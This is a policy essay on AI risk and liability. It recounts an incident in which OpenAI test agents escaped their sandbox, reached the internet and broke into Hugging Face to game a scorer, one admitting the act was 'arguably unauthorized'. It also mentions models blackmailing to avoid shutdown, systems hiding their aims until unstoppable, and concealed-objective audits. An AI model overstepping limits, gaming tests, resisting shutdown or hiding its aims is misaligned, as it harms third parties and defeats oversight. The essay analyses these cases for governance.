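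2. The system will therefore probably end up with aims that differ from the intended ones, and the difference will matter once it can do things it could not do in training.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.
4. A system much more capable than people could secure both, even if people resisted.

One argument that AI systems could escape their builders' control compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. If the argument is right, the builder's motives offer no protection, because a careful company would lose control just as a reckless one would, and everyone would die in either case.

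Much depends on the second and fourth steps. A system with slightly wrong aims might do only slight harm if people noticed and retrained it while they still could. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to hide its aims until it could no longer be stopped. Developers would then have to get the first such system right without being able to test it fully beforehand. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI systems will become more capable faster than people learn to inspect and contain them.

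Even if every step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is correct, someone still has to decide to build the system. Building it more carefully would not help, but refusing to build it would, and the temptation to build depends on what companies and governments expect to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which is a check on those who control the technology. Their argument therefore makes whether to build the most important decision. On their view, an inspector would be of little use without the power to forbid construction, which might save everybody.

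Ordinary moral hazard plays a smaller part here than it did with leaded petrol, because a developer who accepted all four steps would expect to die too. Developers who continue presumably reject at least one step or expect a rival to build the system anyway.

### Five layers of human decisions

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, 2026), Hilbert argues that people remain responsible for AI systems even when nobody chose what the systems did. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers. People choose what the system will optimise, how to train it, where and with what safeguards to deploy it, what to ask of it, and how to watch and correct it afterwards.

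Hilbert compares an AI model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. The second maker is still responsible for that choice if they could foresee that a particular run of numbers would hurt someone. So the less specifically people intended an outcome, the more their responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known about the risk.

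Hilbert argues that the chain from human choices to an AI system's actions would break only if the system replaced its objective with one that derived from no human input, which he says no existing system can do. But the argument from misalignment doesn't require this, because ordinary training can produce aims that nobody intended. Hilbert accepts that training has such effects and replies that they still follow from human choices. He may be right that people are responsible for what AI systems do, and Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right that people could be unable to control them.

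### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they evaded these limits and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI attributes this mainly to a research model it never planned to release.

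Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

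The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

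A human tester would know, without being told, not to break into another company to get the marking scheme. The agents seem to have known this too. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its task, then went back to finding a solution. The robot in the earlier example ignored the vase because its reward didn't cover vases, but these agents could describe the unwritten rule and still broke it. Teaching AI systems to recognise human norms therefore won't be enough if those norms have too little influence on what they do.

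OpenAI's two accounts also allow a comparison between what the agents did unasked and what people at the company noticed or decided:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet | An internal team saw both kinds of activity late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared software service | An alert led staff to the test; they advised that it need not stop |
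| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the intrusion, rebuilt defences and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Re-established contact and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Got an alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

OpenAI made the link nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The staff who investigated in June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Similarly, evidence from Boeing's simulator test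 existed inside the company but didn't reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, with good reason, since a test run with the filters on would partly measure the filters. That reason doesn't justify weak monitoring, because an automated reviewer could watch the agents without stopping them from showing what they could do. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

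The company had also trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During one training run that contributed to the model, complex forms of cheating became more common and earned rewards, which may have taught the model to use them. The impossible tasks then gave it a reason to cheat. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although those 198 made up only 22% of the test. An agent that could earn some credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible would have had less reason to cheat.

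OpenAI had set up the shared software service partly as a safeguard, so that agents could install programs without contacting the internet directly. The agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, so a precaution created a new danger, as the bomber at Thule had.

It is harder to say whether moral hazard explains OpenAI's mistakes. OpenAI would have lost time by stopping the test on 27 June, while much of the harm from continuing fell on another company. But the agents also took control of OpenAI's own systems, which even a purely selfish company would want to prevent. Staff seem to have underestimated what the agents could do together, and a larger penalty would have corrected that only if it had made them check more carefully. The public evidence can't settle the question. OpenAI excluded its own response and the earlier training incidents from METR's investigation, so most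 of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from OpenAI.

Hilbert discusses the incident briefly as a case in which responsibility survives. His layers can be applied to the published facts as follows:

| Layer | Decision in this case |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reward models for completing tasks |
| Training | Encourage persistence and teamwork, and fail to catch some cheating |
| Deployment | Remove filters and connect agents to a shared service |
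| Use | Set tens of thousands of agents to work, some on impossible tasks |
| Duty of care | Let the test continue after the June alert and resume it in July |

OpenAI made the main decisions at every layer, so responsibility is fairly easy to assign in this case, even though control is a hard problem. Others contributed, since the outside software had undiscovered flaws and some Hugging Face users had exposed their passwords or access keys, but none of them set the agents to work. Responsibility is harder to trace when one company trains a model, another builds a product from it and a customer gives the instruction. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes an agent that might divide its work among thousands of others, leaving a chain of decisions that no human could easily reconstruct.

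Talk of AI systems "going rogue" can also obscure these human decisions. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls such language convenient for AI companies, because people who think the agents acted by themselves may ask less about those who set the limits. Since January 2026, however, defendants in California civil cases can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains.

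### Why rival companies had similar failures

Models from companies other than OpenAI also attacked outsiders during tests. Scarcella and Merken (2026) report in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies and that a Meta model breached another during cybersecurity testing. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all major AI companies, including Google.

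Hugging Face may not have been the first outside target of OpenAI's agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers linked the agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of shared software, and that OpenAI said it was investigating the attack.

A shared contractor's mistake might explain some of these failures, because Irregular, a security company, tests models for several AI developers. It can't account for the most serious case, because the Hugging Face agents were working inside OpenAI's own research environment. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate.

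The shared technology better explains the agents' tendency to cheat. The leading companies all use rewards to train their models, and rewards have led AI systems to take shortcuts since at least the boat-racing game. Hilbert also cites a test in which over 80% of leading models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which suggests that rival companies' models can behave alike in the same situation.

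Whether a tendency to cheat leads to a break-in depends on how well people contain and watch the agents, and competition may have affected how well they did so. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had compromised a shared service. A company in less of a hurry might have first found out how the agents had been communicating. But staff who believed they had fixed the fault might have resumed just as quickly without any rivals. The incident involving the UK institute is a reason to doubt that commercial pressure explains every failure, because the institute has no product to launch. However, the models it tests come from companies that do compete.

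A company that runs more tests, or searches its records more thoroughly, may report more incidents than a careless one, so the disclosures don't show which company was most careful. On 7 August, 17 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Scarcella and Merken could list incidents at all three companies. The reports may have clustered partly because that was when the companies looked. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If companies also recorded how many tests they ran and with what safeguards, researchers could compare how often similar models break out under strict and loose containment.

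## Making developers pay: liability and insurance

If AI companies take too much risk because other people would bear the losses, the most direct remedy is to make the companies pay. Tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, already does this up to a point. How much it changes a developer's behaviour depends on what the victim has to prove.

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts judge this partly by what the rest of the industry does. Suppose a company that already follows the usual practice could spend another $10m on a new technique that would cut the harm it expects to cause from $100m to $60m. Under negligence it would gain nothing, because it wouldn't have to pay for that harm anyway. Under strict liability it would save $40m in damages, so it has a reason to buy the technique or even to invent it. This matters for AI because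 the usual practice may not be good enough. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

A negligence standard can also give a company a reason not to look for danger. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a developer may avoid investigating or recording what its models might do because a victim's lawyers could use the records to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so keeping such records is less of a legal risk.

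### Proving fault after Hugging Face

The victim of an AI accident first has to find out who caused it. Someone whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the July 2026 break-in but couldn't identify the model behind it until OpenAI came forward. The victim must then show what reasonable care would have been. This is hard because even developers can't verify that a model is safe, and they hold most of the evidence. Courts may also reject a claim if they think nobody could have foreseen the harm. American states disagree about whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement about liability when people misuse AI.

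If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, the company would have been automatically liable, because employers are responsible for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless, as Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* Its best argument would be that they had weakened the models' safeguards, but Weil was not sure this was unreasonable, given the value of the test. He wrote soon after OpenAI admitted its part. The company's technical report later disclosed that staff had let the test continue after an alert in June, which makes the case for negligence look stronger.

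Legislators could extend the employer's liability rule to AI agents, but it probably wouldn't cover the misaligned systems that people fear most. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same logic, Weil argues, a developer would be liable for a model that broke the law to finish its task, as the agents at Hugging Face did, but probably not for one that pursued an aim of its own.

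Strict liability would cover both. The law already imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals, which remain seriously risky however careful people are. After the break-in, Weil and Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, both called for courts or legislators to add advanced AI to the list. Courts seldom add to the list, and they usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. The limit on sold objects would not have protected OpenAI, because the agents escaped from its own test. But Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with injuries and damaged property, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took data.

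American law was still unsettled when Weil wrote in late July. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer liable, even if it had been careful, when its system did something that would be wrongful if a human did it. This would apply where neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model was at fault. California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence is narrower, because victims must still prove their case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI system will not have to show that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

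### Charging for near misses

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil proposes collecting damages after a smaller accident, while the company can still pay.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers. It deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10m. But the company that deployed the system probably could not have been confident that it would do nothing worse. Suppose the court finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2bn, and Weil would have the company pay this too, as punitive damages of $20m to each victim.

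Suppose a company worth $50bn could halve the risk of the catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%, by spending $500m. The precaution is worth $1bn to society. If the company faces only ordinary damages, the precaution saves it 0.1% of $50bn, or $50m, so it declines. If it expects a smaller accident to happen and a court to award punitive damages, halving the risk also halves the award, and the precaution is well worth the $500m. This incentive is weaker if the company thinks a smaller accident is unlikely.

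| Chance of a smaller accident | Punitive award without the precaution | Company's expected saving from the precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | $50m | Decline |
| 100% | $2bn | $1.05bn | Buy |
| 10% | $2bn | $150m | Decline |
| 10% | $20bn | $1.05bn | Buy |

A court could make up for the low chance of an accident by multiplying the award, as in the last row. But $20bn is 2,000 times the victims' compensation, and American courts are already wary of punitive damages at much lower multiples. Courts or the legislature would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks state courts have the power to do.

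He accepts that the scheme would work badly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason, since they think a sufficiently capable system would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. A company that believed them would expect few smaller accidents, and so few punitive awards.

The award also depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2bn to $200m. Trout expects such estimates to vary so much that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than better precautions. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather leave the estimate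 to a regulator. It is less convincing about incentives, because a developer has to decide on its precautions years before it learns the jury's estimate.

### How much work liability can do

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as filling the gap until governments regulate AI, and as a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. They grant that courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and that an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But a case can take years or decades, and most settle before a judge makes new law. Some harms, such as interference in an election, may give no particular person a claim. The threat of damages also deters a company only as far as the company recognizes the risk, so the developers who press ahead fastest may be the ones who most underestimate it.

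Weil answers that a legislature could settle the rules before any case arises, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. For overconfident companies, he proposes compulsory insurance, with more required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Like a licence, this would take the final decision away from the most optimistic person, and Weil admits that it is partly regulation. After the Hugging Face attack, he added that the requirement should apply once a company starts using a model internally, because the agents in that attack had never been released to the public.

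Liability also doesn't cover some of the harm that companies cause by racing. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. OpenAI might have to pay, but no court would hold Meta responsible for making OpenAI hurry.

A different worry is that liability would stop useful technology. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovation in America has flourished where the threat of lawsuits was limited, as with Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software has had no general legal shield, but it has been hard to sue over, and he thinks changing that could bring its growth to a dramatic halt. All these industries had other advantages, including large amounts of public money in some cases, so his examples don't show how much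 of their success came from limits on lawsuits.

The economic argument is stronger. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $100m, bring other people $300m in benefits and cause $200m in harm. Society would gain $200m, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100m and cancel the project. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this problem, and Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, because excusing a company from liability rewards it for causing harm as well as for doing good. He is right that a subsidy is more precise, but it helps only if a government can recognise the benefits and is willing to pay for them.

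Ball would rather let AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A hospital might get less protection from the developer than a florist, because its uses are riskier. In return for taking part, developers would be immune from tort claims. This could work well between a developer and a customer who understands the product. The difficulty is bystanders, like the city downstream of the polluting firm. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but the two parties would have little reason to offer much to people outside the negotiation unless the law set a minimum. He doesn't claim that contracts would handle catastrophes, and he doubts that ordinary liability does either, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

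### The nuclear precedent

Ball mentions nuclear power as a possible model for catastrophic AI risks. Private insurers would not at first cover commercial reactors, and electricity companies would not build them without cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Cover now comes in two layers. Each operator of a large reactor has to buy $500m of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16bn. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. (In the early decades the government provided the second layer itself, for the crude fee that Trout criticises.)

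Critics call the cap a subsidy because it gives operators free protection against larger losses. The value of that protection depends on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody knows well. An accident costing $100bn would leave $84bn uncovered. If a reactor had a one in a million chance of such an accident each year, the protection would be worth $84,000 a year. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would be worth $8.4m a year.

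The cap also weakens the operator's reason to be careful. In the second layer, the company that has the accident owes no more per reactor than companies that were not involved. It would also lose its own reactor, which is a strong incentive to avoid accidents, but that incentive depends little on how many people live nearby.

The first layer works better. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides it, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. He thinks a high enough cap on liability would do little harm, because beyond some level of damage, greater liability would lead to few further precautions. That may be true of reactors, since engineers already know most of the useful precautions. Weil objects to copying the cap for AI because AI developers don't yet know which precautions are useful. No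 regulator could write rules to make up for the incentive lost under a cap, so he wants the developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something similar to the second nuclear layer, but without limiting what the company at fault has to pay. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. If the damages were $100bn and the company could pay $40bn, its rivals would split the other $60bn in proportion to their risk scores, so a rival with half of their combined score would owe $30bn.

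The main purpose of making developers liable for each other's disasters is to give them a reason to watch each other. Each would gain by sharing its safety techniques and pressing rivals to accept audits. Friedman expects companies to write safety agreements and set up joint insurance funds, as large American law firms have done, and suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law.

When developers share liability, a careless company could leave part of its debts to its rivals. Friedman's simplest answer to this moral hazard is to make the company pay everything it has first, so that it would lose as much as it does today. This preserves its current incentive to be careful but doesn't directly strengthen it. Any improvement has to come from its rivals, who would need to know what it was doing and have some power over it. Friedman also considers letting a failing company survive if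 its collapse would set back safety research, but this would weaken its incentive to be careful unless it had to repay its rivals.

American nuclear operators have shared liability in a similar way since the 1970s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects all their plants. But an operator's share of the cost of another company's accident was then at most $5m for each reactor it ran, so fear for the whole industry's reputation was probably a stronger motive than shared liability.

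The formula for dividing the bill could also undermine the scheme. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and revenue from AI as signs of risk. These are easy to measure, but a developer that spent more on safety without changing any of them would owe just as much. The old nuclear fee had the same flaw. And some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion.

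### When insurers reduce risk

Most of these proposals rely on insurance, which creates moral hazard of its own. In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout asks when insurers' inspections, pricing and research outweigh that hazard. Insurers can make companies more careful only where something was already making them careless, such as competition, overconfidence or a lack of assets. If a company was already taking the right amount of care, insurance could only spread its losses or make it less careful.

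Insurers have a mixed record of improving safety. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients hide damaging information, which reduces the insurers' costs without making anybody safer. Trout thinks strict liability would discourage this, because there would be less to gain from hiding evidence of fault. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it sometimes leads to more small, frequent pollution but reduces catastrophic leaks and spills. One reason is that a single catastrophe could ruin an insurer, so it has to study that danger beforehand, whereas it can learn from small losses as they happen.

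Insurers are best at preventing losses when they cover a few large clients in one industry, especially if the clients own the insurer, because each client then benefits directly when the others are careful. A fund that collects a fixed tax spreads losses but does nothing to prevent them. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, is financed mainly by a charge on each barrel of oil, and a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

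Trout concludes that a law requiring many AI companies to buy, say, $100m of general cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would require only the few frontier developers to insure, for at least $2bn each, against named catastrophes, and would not let them use a subsidiary. His conversations with insurers suggest that some might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured, but few would offer much more than $500m. Governments would therefore have to encourage the developers to form their own joint insurer, or force the insurance industry to create one.

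An insurer for AI would have very little past data. Life insurers coped fairly well with Covid because they had long planned for pandemics, but insurers of business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Even if a specialist AI insurer could not price the risk exactly, it might be able to require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers require clients to use more than a password.

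Trout suggests that a lack of assets may not be the main problem. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20bn of cover, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep that much in cash. He thinks an insurer would help mainly by being more cautious than its clients. This is only an intuition, and it favours Trout's own industry. It also applies only to accidents that cause up to about $20bn in damage. In the example of the $1 trillion catastrophe, the company declined the precaution solely because its assets were limited.

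### Paying before the disaster

For risks too large for any insurer, Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government charge developers in advance, with a fee for each large training run based on the chance of various disasters and how much harm they would do. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the run had a 0.01% chance of causing it, the fee would be $500m. A developer that persuaded experts it had halved the chance would save $250m.

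The government would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by being honest as long as most of the others are. A developer would still want a low estimate for itself, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its own fee. Even then, the fee would be wrong if the experts honestly shared a mistake.

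The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger public grants for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each gave $1m, the project would receive $16m, including $12m from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4m, the project would get no public money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, though companies could cheat by agreeing to support each other's projects.

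The timing of payments matters most for the worst disasters. If a disaster destroyed the developer, its rivals, its insurers and the courts, nobody could collect anything afterwards.

| Scheme | When the developer pays | Would it discourage a risk of human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | After the disaster | No |
| Shared residual liability | After the disaster | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | After a smaller accident | Yes, if a smaller accident is likely to come first |
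| Compulsory insurance | Before, through premiums | Only indirectly |
| Trout's government fee | Before each training run | Yes, if the fee includes that risk |

Insurance can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and extinction would bring no claims. Trout hopes that the precautions insurers demand against large accidents would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for precautions such as better containment of AI agents, but less plausible if the danger comes from a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

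A government fee could include the risk of extinction. US agencies value a life at $10m, so eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion. The fee for a training run with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would be $80bn, and at a one in ten thousand chance it would be $8 trillion. No company could pay the second fee, so it would amount to a ban, which officials would have to enforce before the training began.

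## Regulators, auditors and their own incentives

Any fee, licence or ban depends on officials to enforce it, and officials have their own incentives, as do the private auditors who inspect companies on the public's behalf. The public can rarely see how carefully either group does its job. Officials and auditors may be too lenient because the industry can reward them, or too strict because they would be blamed for a disaster.

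### Capture and over-caution

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule would bring one company $100m a year and cost each of 300 million citizens 33 cents. The company will pay lobbyists to fight for it, while hardly any citizen will bother to learn about it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

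Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Stigler thought established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors, so a costly AI licence might suit a company that could easily afford one. Officials can also come to favour an industry without being bribed, because they depend on it for information and perhaps for their next job. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees for part of its certification work. But industries sometimes lose. American drug companies had resisted much of what became the 1962 drug law, and the makers of leaded petrol fought federal limits as far as the Supreme Court without success. Stigler's theory works best when the public isn't paying attention, and the thalidomide disaster had drawn public attention to drug regulation before the 1962 law passed.

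Officials may also be too cautious. A reviewer who approves a dangerous drug can expect hearings and headlines. If she delays a good drug for a year, the patients it would have saved usually die without anyone blaming her. Sam Peltzman looked for harm from such delays in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After the 1962 law, the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that it harmed patients as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

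Later research suggests that Peltzman blamed the law for too much. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly halved the productivity of research, and other causes explain the remaining threefold fall. But Britain had tightened its own rules after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

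In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) concluded that the agency's standard of evidence was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

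An AI regulator could be too cautious or too permissive. People would blame an official who approved a model that later crippled a hospital, but they would never learn what a delayed model might have discovered. Yet an official who slows AI companies down will hear that she is helping China, a complaint that drug reviewers seldom face. Timing would be hard even without these pressures, because acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

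### The Gujarat experiment

Governments often leave inspection to private auditors, whom the inspected company chooses and pays. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has used this system for pollution since 1996. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the auditors had better reasons to be honest.

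Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
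- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

The other factories kept the ordinary system and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck some of these factories too, without warning the auditors.

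The rechecks revealed widespread cheating. For particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers, auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the true figure was 59%. The auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a factory look legal but not suspiciously clean.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
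| Particulate readings reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings found just below the limit by rechecks | 19% | 14% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the ordinary group about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit, so factories slightly above it had less to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty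 factories in the ordinary group also account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay incentive had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. If factories could still choose their auditors, even an auditor who expected rechecks would gain from a reputation for leniency.

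### When an AI company chooses its own auditor

Gujarat's ordinary audit system had strict rules. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Cheating was still widespread, so qualifications and rotation rules are probably not enough for AI either if the company still picks and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the tests.

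The problem could be worse for AI because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with six possible clients would risk losing a large share of its business by offending one. Rechecking is also harder, since no instrument measures a model's safety the way a gauge measures soot. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so two honest auditors could run the same test and both get misleading results.

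One way around this is to plant a known flaw and see whether the auditor finds it, which is close to a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues cite. Anthropic has tried something similar, but to study auditing methods, not to police auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. This suggests that auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has.

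The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most of these matters to the companies. Each company promises internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

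Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence means. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so stricter professional standards might bring it business, but the gap she describes is real. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. The auditors in Gujarat already had the qualifications, but independent review could help more if the reviewers repeat some of the tests as well as reading the paperwork.

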